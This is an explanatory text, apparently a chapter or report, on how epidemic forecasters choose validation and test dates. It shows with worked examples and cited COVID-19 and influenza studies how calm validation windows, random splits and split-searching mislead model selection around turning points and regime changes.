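The wide interval is the better choice once more than one date in 20 is a turn. This threshold does not depend on the particular numbers in the example. Moving both limits outward by a distance d worsens the score by 2d on every date and improves it by 40d on each date when the outcome lies at least d beyond the old limit. The two effects balance when the share of such dates is 2/40, or 5%, which is the probability that a 95% interval leaves outside. If a forecaster knew that any surprise would be upward, as in early winter, raising only the upper limit would be enough. The interval from 950 to 1,300 always scores 350 here, and it beats the narrow one once more than one date in 40 is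 a turn.

If the validation window contains no turns, p = 0 and the second term of the formula disappears. The narrow interval then wins with a score of 100 against 600, and would win by the same margin even if its score at a turn were 100,000. A still narrower interval, from 1,010 to 1,030, would score 20 and beat both. The narrow interval is the better forecast for weeks without turns, but it is a mistake to use it in other weeks.

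The same thing happens to the central forecast. In weeks of perfectly steady growth, a model that extends the latest growth rate is exactly right, and any model that expects growth to slow forecasts too low. A researcher who tunes on those weeks will choose full extrapolation, which overshot badly after the peak in the earlier hospital example.

Averaging over more weeks reduces noise, so long averages tend to score better in calm periods, but they are slow to reflect a sudden change. Suppose the reproduction number jumps from 0.9 to 1.3, and a model estimates it with a simple four-week average. After one week the estimate is 1.0, which suggests a flat epidemic, and after two weeks it is still only 1.1. In *Conditional Inverse Learning of Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers Inference*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that widely used estimation methods detect abrupt changes late because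 they assume the reproduction number is constant within a sliding window.

A recent automated system can choose a forecasting model using a window with no turns. *EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which a language model plans the analysis for more than 50 infectious diseases. Where there is enough history, the software compares over 30 forecasting models. For a four-week forecast, it sets aside the latest four weeks, has every model predict them from the earlier data, and keeps the model with the smallest mean squared error. If those four weeks were calm, the choice is based on no evidence about how the models perform at turns. Squared error also ignores the width of the prediction intervals, so even a window with a turn would not favour a model with better-calibrated intervals.

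There is a reasonable case for relying on recent weeks, because they are often the best guide to the next few. *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026) argues that weights based on long archives adapt too slowly when the relative skill of models changes quickly, although it also warns that a model that does well in a steady decline may miss a new wave. EpiGuard did have lower average errors than seven other forecasting systems on Chinese and US data. But its selection step added little to the best single model in its pool. On a scaled error where lower is better, EpiGuard scored 0.90 on the US data, while one fixed model scored 0.92. On the Chinese data EpiGuard scored 1.38, and another fixed model did better with 1.34. (Nobody would have known in advance which fixed model to use.)

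These averages do not show how the platform performs at turning points. Wei and colleagues report one outbreak of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, in which EpiGuard's forecast rose before the official notice while the other methods' forecasts stayed near the earlier level. This is encouraging, but one outbreak cannot show how often the four-week rule picks the wrong model.

### How many dates would be enough?

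The obvious remedy is to test on more dates. Suppose that one date in ten is a turn and that turns occur independently. The probability that six validation dates include no turn is then 0.9⁶, or 0.53, so the narrow interval scores better about half the time, even though the wide one is better in the long run. With 30 dates, that probability falls to 0.04.

The probability of choosing the wrong interval does not fall as far. If exactly one of the 30 dates is a turn, the narrow interval's total is 29 × 100 + 10,100 = 13,000, and the wide interval's is 18,000. The narrow interval still has the lower total because one turn in 30 is below the threshold of one in 20. Including this case raises the probability of a wrong choice to 0.18.

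In real epidemics, turning weeks also come in runs rather than independently, because an epidemic that starts to surge this week will probably still be surging next week. The last column of the table covers the case where one week in ten is still a turning week, but these weeks come in runs that average four weeks and the validation dates are consecutive.

| Weekly validation dates | No turn, independent dates | Narrow interval wins, independent dates | Narrow interval wins, turns in runs |
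|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 12 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 52 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

When turning weeks come in runs, testing on 30 consecutive weeks gives a researcher about the same chance of choosing the wrong model as testing on six independent dates. Thirty weeks still contain three turning weeks on average, but these fall in fewer than one run on average, so many 30-week stretches have no turning weeks and a few have a whole run. Even a full year of weekly forecasts leads to the wrong choice almost four times in ten. The chance of a wrong choice depends on how many separate turns the window contains, and extending the window by neighbouring weeks adds turns slowly.

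The figures come from a deliberately simple case with two candidate models and two possible outcomes. Real turning points vary in size, and a severe one could outweigh many calm weeks by itself. A window with one large turning point might then lead the researcher to choose intervals that are too wide. With more candidates, a model is also more likely to win by luck.

### Noise, or a process that has changed

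An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training data. More data from the same process help, because these patterns tend to average out. A test on later calm weeks should also reveal overfitting, because the patterns will not recur. Researchers sometimes use the term more loosely, for any failure on new data.

Data from more calm weeks can reduce random error in a forecast, but not the error caused by a change in the epidemic itself. If weekly estimates of the growth rate have a typical error of ten percentage points and the errors are independent, averaging four calm weeks reduces the error to five points, and averaging 100 reduces it to one. If a lockdown then changes the true rate from growth of 20% a week to a decline of 20%, the forecast will be wrong by about 40 points, however many calm weeks went into the average. The extra weeks may even do harm, because a model that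 bases its intervals on the precision of the old estimate will produce narrower intervals around a rate that no longer applies.

*EpiEvolve* (2026) contains a likely example. It tested models that classified the trend in COVID-19 hospital admissions in US states, in 81 weekly rounds between June 2021 and December 2022. The accuracy of a model that was not updated during the test collapsed when the BA.5 variant arrived and stayed low through the later BQ.1 period. Overfitting to noise was probably not the cause, because it would normally show up in the first weeks of new data, and the collapse came about a year into the test. A system that kept learning from its earlier forecasts lost less accuracy each time the variant changed and recovered sooner. It still lost some because it could learn about a new variant only after the variant had begun to affect admissions.

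A model can fail at a turning point even when the rules of the epidemic stay the same and the model has direct data on the epidemic's state. In *How (Not) to Hybridize Neural and Mechanistic Models for Epidemiological Forecasting*, Su, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on the susceptible, infected and removed shares from the first fifth of simulated SIR epidemics. The networks matched the training period almost exactly but failed to forecast the rest. The training data did not include the phase in which a shortage of susceptible people brings an epidemic down, and the networks' structure did not imply it.

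Su and colleagues then penalised the networks for breaking the SIR equations, and the forecasts became accurate even when the training data covered only infections. But when immunity wore off and the data covered only infections, the same method made serious errors over long horizons. Another hybrid model handled simulated epidemics with waning immunity but failed on real influenza data with several waves.

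A mechanistic model trained on calm weeks can thus still help at a turning point, if its mechanism is the one that causes the turn. Good scores in calm weeks cannot confirm that it is. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) makes the general point that a model can predict well in the short term even when its structural assumptions are wrong.

### When nobody could have foreseen the change

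No analysis of case counts in early autumn 2021 would have revealed the Omicron variant, which nobody had yet detected. It may seem unfair to blame a model, or the researcher who chose it, for missing a turn like this. One could argue that scores on test dates around an unpredictable turn reflect only luck.

But a forecaster can know how often surges occur without knowing when the next one will come, and an interval can reflect that frequency. In the example above, the wide interval has the same centre as the narrow one and doesn't indicate which week will bring 1,300 patients. It does better because its width accounts for how often such weeks occur. If one week in ten brings a surge of that size, a 95% interval that excludes those weeks understates how often surges occur.

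Some uncertainty would remain even with complete knowledge of the disease. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* analyses small outbreaks that are bound to die out, assuming every parameter is known exactly. Because transmission is random, the standard deviation of the final size exceeds the mean once each patient infects more than about 0.41 others on average. A narrow forecast interval for such an outbreak would overstate how precisely its size can be predicted.

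*Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of forecast intervals that held even when the median forecast failed. In the model, people take more precautions as infections rise, and the strength of that response determines whether the epidemic has one large peak or a series of waves. The researchers fitted the model to 60 days of simulated data, 200 times for each of six epidemic patterns, with errors of up to 20% in the assumed properties of the disease. Near the boundary between two patterns, small errors in the estimated response led to very different epidemics, and the median forecast could miss the peaks. The 95% bands still contained the true course. However, the same model had generated the data, so it could always represent the true course, which isn't guaranteed with a real variant or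 policy.

In calm weeks, though, the wide interval's score is 500 points higher, and so worse, than the narrow one's, and a hospital that sees a range of 700 to 1,300 every week may start to ignore it. If turns make up only one week in 50, the narrow interval is the better choice even though it fails badly at turns. The best model would widen its intervals only when the risk of a turn is high. Suppose turns occur in one week in ten, and a model could flag one week in five as risky, including every week with a turn. With the wide interval in those weeks and the narrow one in the rest, its average score would be 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 600 = 200, compared with 600 for always using the wide interval. But a modeller needs data that include some turns to learn which weeks are risky, or to check that a model has learned it.

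A wide interval also does not protect against changes far larger than past ones. If 3,000 patients arrived, the narrow interval would score 78,100 and the wide one 68,600, and a hospital relying on either would be unprepared. For a new virus, or the first lockdown in a century, there may be no useful record of how often such changes happen or how large they are.

A forecaster can at least state the conditions under which the interval should hold. Acar, Er and colleagues (2021), in *Projecting the course of COVID-19 in Turkey*, projected daily cases for three weeks from 6 June 2020. Their checks suggested that the 95% intervals would hold for about the first 12 days, as long as people continued to follow the rules and nothing drastic changed in testing or treatment. They expected a drastic change in the epidemic to make the forecast fail, and proposed using such a failure as a sign that something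 had changed. This is a sensible use of a model tuned in calm weeks, but the warning comes only after cases have moved outside the interval.

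## How do forecasters choose the dates on which they test a model?

A forecaster with a few years of data must decide which dates to use for fitting a model, which for choosing among candidate models, and which for the final test. Forecasters divide the dates in several standard ways, and the choice of method can reverse the ranking of two models.

The table below applies the main schemes to ten weeks of admissions at a hypothetical hospital. Admissions stay near 100 for six weeks, rise by 30% a week to a peak in week 8, and then fall by 20% a week. F marks a week used to fit the model, T marks a week used to test it, and a dash marks a week used for neither.

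| Scheme | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 100 | 98 | 102 | 99 | 101 | 100 | 130 | 169 | 135 | 108 |
| Random split | F | F | F | T | F | F | T | F | T | F |
| Single chronological split | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | T | T | T |
| Rolling origin, growing window, step 1 | F | F | F | F | F | F | T | – | – | – |
| Rolling origin, growing window, step 2 | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | T | – | – |
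| Rolling origin, fixed window, step 1 | – | – | F | F | F | F | T | – | – | – |
| Rolling origin, fixed window, step 2 | – | – | – | F | F | F | F | T | – | – |
| Whole season left out (weeks 7–9) | F | F | F | F | F | F | T | T | T | F |
| Hand-picked dates | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | T | – | T |

The two forecasts from the earlier hospital example show how much the choice of test dates matters. The flat forecast extends the latest value, and the growth forecast extends the latest growth rate. They have the following errors one week ahead.

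| Week forecast | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat forecast, error | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 30 | 39 | 34 | 27 |
| Growth forecast, error | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 31 | 0 | 85 | 0 |

Over all eight weeks, the average errors are nearly equal, at 17.5 and 17.1. In the four calm weeks, the flat forecast has the smaller error because the growth forecast extrapolates noise. After that, which forecast does better depends on which weeks the test includes.

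### Random splits

A random split assigns each date to fitting or testing by chance. This works well when the examples are unrelated, but neighbouring weeks of an epidemic are closely related. In the table, the random split tests the model on weeks 4, 7 and 9 and fits it to data that include the weeks on either side. A model that averaged the two neighbouring weeks would have an average error of 3.5 admissions, compared with 22.3 for the flat forecast in the same weeks. Forecasters could not have calculated that average at the time, because it requires the following week's count.

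Yeung, Roewer-Despres and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Growth in Confirmed COVID-19 Infection Cases*, predicted the 14-day growth of confirmed cases in 114 countries from policy measures, cultural scores and recent case numbers, using data from April to September 2020. When they split the data randomly into training and test sets, the best model explained 96% of the variation in growth. When they fitted the models to the earliest 70% of the data and tested them on later dates, the best model explained only 51%.

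The samples were daily and each outcome covered 14 days, so the outcomes for two neighbouring days overlapped by 13 days. Under the random split, a model could therefore do well by reproducing the outcome from its training data for the same country on the day before or after.

The choice of split also changed which model performed best. Under the random split, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had an average error of 0.031. AdaBoost, which builds a series of small trees that each concentrate on earlier mistakes, had an error five times as large. On the later dates, AdaBoost had a slightly lower error than the random forest, 0.089 compared with 0.105. Even this test was not fully independent, because the researchers divided the later dates at random between validation and testing, so they chose each model's settings on days scattered among the days on which they then judged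 it.

### One cut in time

A single chronological split fits the model to everything before one date and tests it on what follows. This keeps future data out of the fitting, but the result depends on what came after the split. If the test in the ten-week example starts in week 8, the growth forecast has the lower average error, at 28.3 compared with 33.3 for the flat forecast. If it starts in week 9, the flat forecast has the lower average error, at 30.5 compared with 42.4 for the growth forecast.

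Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) report in *SPATIALEPIBENCH* that single cuts are common in research on models that use data from neighbouring regions. They list four such models and find that none of the original papers repeated the test at successive origins.

Su and colleagues split each series into training and test data according to the shape of the epidemic. For a simulated epidemic with a single wave, they fit the model to the first 10% of the series, so that it has to forecast through the peak. When there are several waves, they split the series after at least one full cycle, near the start of a new wave. This rule is sensible because splitting at an arbitrary date might leave only the quiet end of an epidemic for testing.

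Their US data on flu-like illness run from mid-2022 to mid-2025, and a cut 70% of the way through falls around the end of August 2024. Each model therefore had to forecast the whole 2024–25 season from one date. EpiNode, the researchers' own combination of neural networks and a compartmental model, had less than half the error of the next-best model. On average it put the peak in the right week, while five of the other models were 28 weeks off. These large differences come from a single forecast date and a single winter. When the researchers repeated the runs from different random starting values, EpiNode's peak date varied by only 0.7 weeks. This shows that the training was stable, but it doesn't show how the model would do in another season.

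### What carried over in Massachusetts and California

A researcher can keep the validation window separate from the test period by cutting the data at two dates. Reich, Wang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator*, which forecast daily COVID-19 hospital admissions in California and Massachusetts up to 28 days ahead. All their models predicted admissions from recent values. Some used only hospital data, and others added reported cases, counted by test date or report date. Each choice of data was run with 56 settings, which gave 168 models in Massachusetts and 224 in California, where there were two versions of the report-date series.

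The validation window covered weekly forecasts from 7 December 2020 to 7 June 2021. The test period ran from 14 June 2021 to 30 May 2022 and included the Delta and Omicron waves. Only the best model for each type of input went on to the test.

| State | Extra input | Rank in validation | WIS in validation | WIS in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Cases by test date | 1 of 224 | 104.8 | 141.3 |
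| California | Cases by report date (Johns Hopkins) | 6 of 224 | 114.1 | 130.2 |
| California | Cases by report date (state) | 8 of 224 | 115.4 | 139.3 |
| California | None | 18 of 224 | 124.8 | 130.0 |
| Massachusetts | Cases by test date | 1 of 168 | 17.2 | 29.2 |
| Massachusetts | Cases by report date | 8 of 168 | 18.6 | 24.1 |
| Massachusetts | None | 16 of 168 | 19.6 | 26.4 |

In both states the winner in validation came last in the test. (It came last among three or four finalists. The researchers did not report test scores for the hundreds of models they had already dropped.)

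In Massachusetts, the model with test-date cases was more accurate than the others in 13 of the 15 weeks from November 2021 to February 2022. Most of its error came from the other two weeks, which were close to the Omicron peak. On 3 January 2022, when the state had 339 admissions, it predicted 1,559 for 31 January. The model that used only hospital data predicted 441, and the actual number was 198.

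The same input had helped at the start of the Delta wave. On 12 July 2021, the California model with test-date cases predicted 699 admissions for 9 August. The model without cases predicted 458, and the one with Johns Hopkins cases predicted 319. The actual number was 976. Test-date cases seem to have made the model follow trends more quickly, which improved its forecasts as admissions rose but worsened them at the peak.

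The validation window included a turning point, the peak in California's admissions in early January 2021, so a calm window alone does not explain the leading model's error. Omicron was much faster than the earlier waves. Massachusetts cases quadrupled in the three weeks before the January forecast, and there was no sign in the validation results that the model would extend such a rise for another month.

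Calibration carried over from validation to the test better than the models' ranking did. The selected models' 95% intervals contained at least 97% of outcomes in validation and between 89% and 94% in the test. The finalists had similar scores for forecasts less than two weeks ahead, so picking the wrong one made little difference at those horizons.

Case reporting changed during the test period. From July 2021, Massachusetts consistently reported zero cases on weekends and holidays, which had almost never happened during validation, and California did the same from April 2022. Models that had done well in validation then did much worse. Reich and colleagues responded by smoothing the case data and repeating the selection, which they acknowledge could have introduced some overfitting. They argue that a forecaster working at the time would have noticed the zeros and done something similar.

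### Moving the origin forward

A rolling origin keeps the result from depending on a single split of the data. As the origin moves, forecasters can keep all the earlier data (a growing window) or drop the oldest week each time they add a new one (a fixed window). They can also combine schemes. The Massachusetts and California study used a rolling origin with a growing window inside both its validation window and its test period.

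In *COVID-19 Forecasting from U.S. Wastewater Surveillance Data*, Alhassan, Karami and colleagues (2025) used a fixed window of ten weeks. They forecast the level of virus in wastewater one to four weeks ahead, nationally and in four regions, from 133 weekly starting dates between March 2022 and September 2024. No single model did best at every horizon. Standard statistical models did best one to two weeks ahead in most regions, while ensembles of models that treat the epidemic as a sum of overlapping waves did best at three to four weeks.

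The forecasts from the 133 origins overlapped heavily. Those made one week apart shared nine of their ten fitting weeks and three of their four target weeks. The two and a half years also contained only a few waves.

Lyu and colleagues apply the same rolling scheme to 11 datasets. They refit each model from scratch every eight steps on the latest 100 observations, using the first 80 for training and the last 20 for validation. They then test it on the next eight forecast origins. No model beat persistence in even half of its forecasts, and the models strongly underpredicted during outbreaks.

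A step is a day in nine of the datasets and a week in the other two. One hundred observations cover nearly two years of weekly influenza data but only about 14 weeks of daily COVID-19 data, which is shorter than many epidemic waves. The researchers chose each model's main settings once, on the first 100 observations, and kept them for the rest of the test. For daily data, they validated those settings on about three weeks near the start of the series. Using the same rule everywhere makes the comparison fair, but some models might have done better with a longer history or updated settings.

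A rolling origin also leaves the mix of weeks unchanged, so a mostly calm series still gives a mostly calm test.

### Leaving out a season, or picking dates by hand

Influenza epidemics come in winter, so a researcher can leave out one winter, fit the model to all the others, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each winter. Every test then contains a complete rise and fall. This is attractive when there are only five or six winters of data, because each fit leaves out only one.

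However, this scheme also trains the model on later winters. If a new reporting rule took effect in the fourth winter, a model tested on the third has already been trained on data from after the change. In the ten-week example, the data for week 10 show that admissions soon return to about 108, so a model fitted to them can learn that the surge is short. This scheme can show whether a model forecasts well in an unfamiliar season, but it does not reproduce what a forecaster would have known at the time.

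Yeung and colleagues similarly split their data by place, leaving out about a tenth of the countries at a time. Their best model then explained 57% of the variation, far below the 96% from the random split, even though it had been trained on data from the same months of the pandemic in other countries.

Researchers can also pick the test dates by hand. If they pick weeks 8 and 10 in the example, the growth forecast is almost perfect and the flat forecast is off by 33 on average. If they pick week 9, the flat forecast is much more accurate. Hand-picked dates are useful as illustrations alongside results for the whole test period, like the July 2021 and January 2022 forecasts above. They can also make a fair test if the researcher sets a rule for choosing them before seeing any scores, such as placing origins around known regime changes.

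### How much history to use

In every scheme except the random split, forecasters must choose how far back the fitting data should go. As with the averages described earlier, short windows are noisy, and long ones mix old regimes with the current one.

Suppose a model estimates the weekly growth rate by averaging the last n weeks, and each week's figure has a typical error of σ. If the true rate changed by Δ recently, and k of the n weeks come from before the change, then

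(typical error of the average)² = σ²/n + (kΔ/n)²

The first term is noise, which falls as the window grows. The second is the error from mixing regimes. With σ at ten percentage points and a change four weeks ago, the typical errors in percentage points are:

| Length of window | No change | Change of 5 points | Change of 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 4 weeks | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
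| 8 weeks | 3.5 | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| 52 weeks | 1.4 | 4.8 | 36.9 |

The best window starts at the change if the change was large, but includes some older data if it was small, because four extra weeks then reduce the noise more than they distort the average. However, four weeks after a change, nobody knows for certain how large it was, or sometimes even whether it happened.

Economists study this problem as one of structural breaks, which are lasting changes in the relationships a model relies on. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* (Rossi and Inoue, 2012) describes two responses by Pesaran and Timmermann (2007). One is cross-validation, which tries several window lengths and keeps the one that best predicts data held back from fitting. The other is to average the forecasts made with each length. Averaging is the more cautious choice for an epidemic, because cross-validation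 depends on the held-back weeks resembling the weeks to come.

Alhassan and colleagues say they chose a ten-week window for similar reasons, to have enough data to capture recent dynamics while limiting the influence of older observations and possible breaks. Ten weeks is very little data for some of their models. The version with two overlapping waves has seven parameters to estimate from ten observations.

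Forecasters must also choose the length of the validation window. In *Development of forecast models for COVID-19 hospital admissions*, Taghia, Kulyk and colleagues (2022) describe 21-day forecasts that planners used at two Swedish hospitals in 2021. Each week, the researchers held back validation sets of between one and six weeks, kept the settings that did best on average across all of them, and refitted the model to the full history.

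Using sets of several lengths avoids relying on one arbitrary length, but it favours recent weeks. If six sets, one to six weeks long, all ended on the latest date and counted equally, the latest week would carry about 41% of the weight and the earliest less than 3%. A one-week set also cannot check the second or third week of a 21-day forecast.

The hospital models often learned to "repeat the past", which gave them a misleadingly low error. Taghia and colleagues attribute this to admissions that stayed steady for long stretches and rarely changed suddenly. Varying the length of the validation set could not solve the problem if all six weeks were steady. Instead, they added a penalty for forecasts that resembled the recent past, and asked hospital experts to check by eye whether the models caught important changes in trend. The penalty assumes that the future will differ from the past, which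 is reasonable for a hospital worried about surges but will sometimes cause false alarms.

### Trained and untrained ensembles

A forecast hub faces the same trade-off when it combines models. An untrained ensemble treats all models alike, for example by taking the median of their forecasts, while a trained ensemble gives more weight to models with better past scores. The organisers of a trained ensemble must therefore decide how far back to count those scores.

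If a hub gives all the weight to whichever model did better in the latest week, its weights can be a week out of date. This happens twice with the two forecasts in the ten-week example. The growth forecast had no error in week 8, so the hub uses it for week 9 and is 85 admissions too high. An equal average of the two forecasts would have been 59 too high. The hub then switches to the flat forecast for week 10 and misses by 27, while the equal average would have missed by 13.

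Longer records make the weights more stable, but they help only if the same models keep performing well. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2023) concluded that an equally weighted median was a good choice when the members' relative accuracy was unstable, and that trained weights could help when some members had consistently performed well. In the wastewater results, the unweighted ensembles also did better than weighted versions built from the same family of models at three to four weeks ahead, particularly for the nation, the Midwest and the West.

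Choosing the one model that performs best in a validation window is an extreme case of training an ensemble, in which one model gets all the weight. This approach selected the wrong model in Massachusetts and California.

### Finding a split that gives the desired result

With all these choices, a researcher can find a favourable result without intending to. Here are the average errors in the ten-week example for each possible start of the test.

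| First test week | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat forecast | 17.5 | 19.4 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 30.5 | 27.0 |
| Growth forecast | 17.1 | 18.7 | 20.6 | 23.8 | 29.0 | 28.3 | 42.4 | 0.2 |

Someone promoting the growth forecast could report only the last column, and someone who preferred the flat forecast could report only the column before it. Both numbers would be correct, but the full table shows that the two models perform similarly over long tests and that the large differences come from one or two weeks.

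Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated how often searching for the best split between fitting and test data produces a false discovery. In their example, a forecaster adds a useless predictor to a simple model and tests whether it improves the forecasts. At the usual 5% significance level, the test should wrongly show an improvement 5% of the time. If the forecaster tries every split between 10% and 90% of the data and reports the best result, this error rate rises to about 15%. With five useless predictors, it is nearly 22%.

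The false discoveries came mostly from late splits, which leave a short test period. Trying only split points between 80% and 90% of the way through the data was enough to push the error rate above 10%. Early splits were also better at detecting real improvements, because they leave more data for the test. With epidemics, however, an early split may mean that forecasting starts before the training data include a complete wave. A growing window reduces this problem by adding new data to the training set as the test goes on.

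Results from real data can depend just as much on where the data are split. Hansen and Timmermann compared a simple model of US stock returns with a constant forecast, using monthly data from 1926 to 2010 and test periods that began at different dates between 1934 and 2002. Their test statistic, which is positive when the model does better, ranged from −6.77 to 2.01.

Forecasters are equally free to choose the length of the fitting window. Rossi and Inoue note that published studies of monthly exchange rates used windows of 93, 120 and 216 months, and that each study usually reported only one. They also warn of the opposite error, in which a researcher tries a single arbitrary length and misses a real improvement that would have appeared at other lengths.

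Both pairs of economists propose testing across the whole range of choices and correcting for having searched it. Rossi and Inoue compare the largest or the average test statistic across window lengths with a threshold that accounts for the search. Hansen and Timmermann take the smallest p-value across all splits of the data, where a p-value is the probability of a result at least as favourable if the extra predictor were useless. With one extra predictor, that smallest p-value must be below 1.3% to keep the false-positive rate at 5%.

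These exact thresholds may not hold for epidemics, because the calculations assume stable relationships. But a researcher can plot the relative WIS against the start of the test without this assumption. If a model leads wherever the test starts, the choice of split did not create the lead. If the lead appears or vanishes when a particular week enters the test, the plot shows which week. Fixing the split in advance, ideally in a public plan, also prevents a researcher from searching for a favorable split.

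Hansen and Timmermann note that even if each researcher tries only one split, the community may collectively have tried many and learned which ones give good results. This could well have happened with COVID-19, where many teams have worked on the same few public datasets. Plotting the results for every split does not add evidence. If a series contains only one major turning point, every test period that includes it depends on that same event.

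## How is a back-test on several start dates built when one includes a regime change?

To test how a model performs around a regime change, a researcher has to deliberately start some forecasts near the change and compare them with forecasts started in calmer weeks. An early COVID-19 study tried this with just two start dates.

### New York City in March and July 2020

*Estimating, monitoring, and forecasting COVID-19 epidemics* (Albani, Velho and Zubelli, 2021) fitted a compartmental model to New York City's daily reports and tested its forecasts from two start dates. The first forecast used data up to 19 March 2020 and covered the week from 20 March. A state of emergency had begun on 12 March, and transmission dropped sharply around 19 March as people stayed at home. The second forecast used data up to 23 July and covered the 20 days from 24 July, after the city had contained the first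 wave.

| Forecast period | Total for the period | Forecast | 90% interval | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Infections | 27,838 | 8,544–61,140 | 25,876 |
| March | Hospital admissions | 5,456 | 2,181–10,819 | 6,141 |
| March | Deaths | 245 | 143–390 | 465 |
| July–August | Infections | 6,262 | 5,581–11,754 | 6,654 |
| July–August | Hospital admissions | 602 | 534–1,057 | 736 |
| July–August | Deaths | 297 | 193–393 | 147 |

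Both times, infections and admissions fell within the 90% intervals and deaths fell outside them. In March the model predicted about half as many deaths as occurred, and in summer about twice as many.

Albani and colleagues call the accuracy satisfactory in both periods, which is fair for the central forecasts of infections. But the March interval for infections runs from 8,500 to 61,000, so wide that it was almost certain to contain the actual number and too wide for a hospital to plan with. Its upper limit is seven times its lower limit, compared with about twice in July.

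The model held the death rate at its value on the last day of data. That rate was probably still too low in March, because many of the patients who would die had only just entered hospital, and it was evidently too high by late July. A test on infections alone would not have revealed either error.

The two tests also set future transmission differently. In March the model kept transmission at its estimate for the final day, while in July it used the average of the last 11 days. An 11-day average in March would have included the rapid spread from before the measures and probably made the forecast far too high. A forecaster working on 19 March could not have known that using the last day would give the better forecast.

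The choice of 19 March has a similar problem. The researchers found that date by fitting their own model to data that ran until August, so they already knew when the change happened. They also had no baseline forecast for comparison.

### The procedure in order

A more careful back-test would follow these steps.

1. List the regimes in the data and date each change. Use evidence from outside the forecasts, such as genetic sequencing, a lockdown order or a notice of new reporting rules.
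2. Choose the origins and write down the reason for each before running any model. Settle the models, horizons, baseline and score at the same time.
3. Include origins in calm weeks, just before the change, at the change, and in each of the next few weeks.
4. At each origin, refit every model using only data up to that date, and choose its settings by the same rule every time.
5. Forecast every horizon, with prediction intervals.
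6. Score each forecast, and the baseline's forecast for the same week, against what happened.
7. Report the result for every planned date, including any on which a model failed to run.

A regime change often has two dates, one for its cause and one for its first effect on the data. In New York these were a week apart. A start date of 12 March would have been a harder test than 19 March, because the case counts did not yet reflect the emergency measures. Recording both dates shows what a forecaster could have seen at each start date.

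A list of known events can also be incomplete. *EpiEvolve* forecast COVID-19 trends through four changes of variant. Its detector reacted to new variants and to unusually large forecast errors. Large errors alone triggered it three more times, so something other than a new variant had probably disrupted the forecasts. A researcher can add such dates to the list for a future test, but adding them to the current test would mean choosing dates by their results.

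The number of origins needed before the change depends on the horizon. A forecast made in week o for h weeks ahead crosses a change in week c only if

o < c ≤ o + h

With weekly start dates, one forecast crosses each regime change at a one-week horizon, and four do at a four-week horizon. In a year with 52 weekly start dates and two changes, only 4% of the one-week forecasts and 15% of the four-week forecasts cross a change.

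The next table compares three methods of forecasting admissions two weeks ahead, to show what can be learned from each kind of origin. Two are the flat and growth forecasts used earlier, and the third extends the average growth rate of the last four weeks. Admissions at a hypothetical hospital fall by 10% a week and reach 100 in week 0. A new variant then makes them grow by 30% a week, starting in week 1.

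| Origin | Reason for including it | Outcome two weeks later | Latest value | Latest growth | Four-week growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week −3 | Calm, and the forecast ends before the change | 111 | 137 | 111 | 111 |
| Week −1 | The forecast ends in the first week of growth | 130 | 111 | 90 | 90 |
| Week 0 | Last data before the change | 169 | 100 | 81 | 81 |
| Week 1 | First data after the change | 220 | 130 | 220 | 127 |
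| Week 2 | Second week of new data | 286 | 169 | 286 | 198 |
| Week 4 | Growth fills the four-week average | 483 | 286 | 483 | 483 |

A test that used only weeks −3 and 4 would find both growth methods perfect. Weeks −1 and 0 show that both fail when the change comes, but they fail by the same amount. Only the origins in weeks 1 and 2 separate them, because the four-week average still includes the old decline. (Real counts are noisy, so the latest growth rate would do much worse in calm weeks than it does here.)

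A start date just before an unannounced change tests a model's prediction intervals more than its central forecast, as the Omicron example showed. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (Temfack and Wyse, 2025) simulates an epidemic in which the transmission rate stays low until day 80 and then nearly triples in about two weeks. Two models were given the data up to day 79 and used to forecast the next 21 days. Neither model predicted the surge, nor did a weighted average of the two, because the data contained no early sign of it. Start dates after the change show how quickly a model adjusts.

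A researcher who uses the back-test to choose a model needs a second regime change for the final test. Otherwise, the model may have been chosen only because it suited the first one. The Massachusetts and California study described earlier had a turning point in its validation window, but the models that did best in that window came last when Omicron arrived.

### Three waves fixed in advance

*Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* tested trained ensembles on daily US cases in three waves: June to September 2020, November 2020 to February 2021, and July to October 2021. The researchers fixed these periods before comparing any methods.

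Each wave had six calibration windows, the stretches of data to which the models were fitted. In one design, each window lasted ten days and started ten days after the one before. In the other, the windows all began on the same day and grew from 30 to 80 days. Forecasts covered five and ten days for the short windows, and ten and 30 days for the growing windows. Three waves, two designs and two horizons per design make 12 configurations.

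The ensembles combined ten models, including compartmental models, growth curves and standard time-series methods. Three adaptive rules, taken from the problem of a gambler choosing among slot machines, shifted weight towards models with smaller errors while keeping some weight on the others. Each rule had two versions. One took a weighted average of the models' forecasts, and the other drew one model at random for each day, with the weights as probabilities.

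| Method | Mean WIS | 95% interval coverage | Mean width of 95% interval | Beat the simple average in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best adaptive rule, random draws | 24,439 | 90.8% | 203,882 | 6 of 12 |
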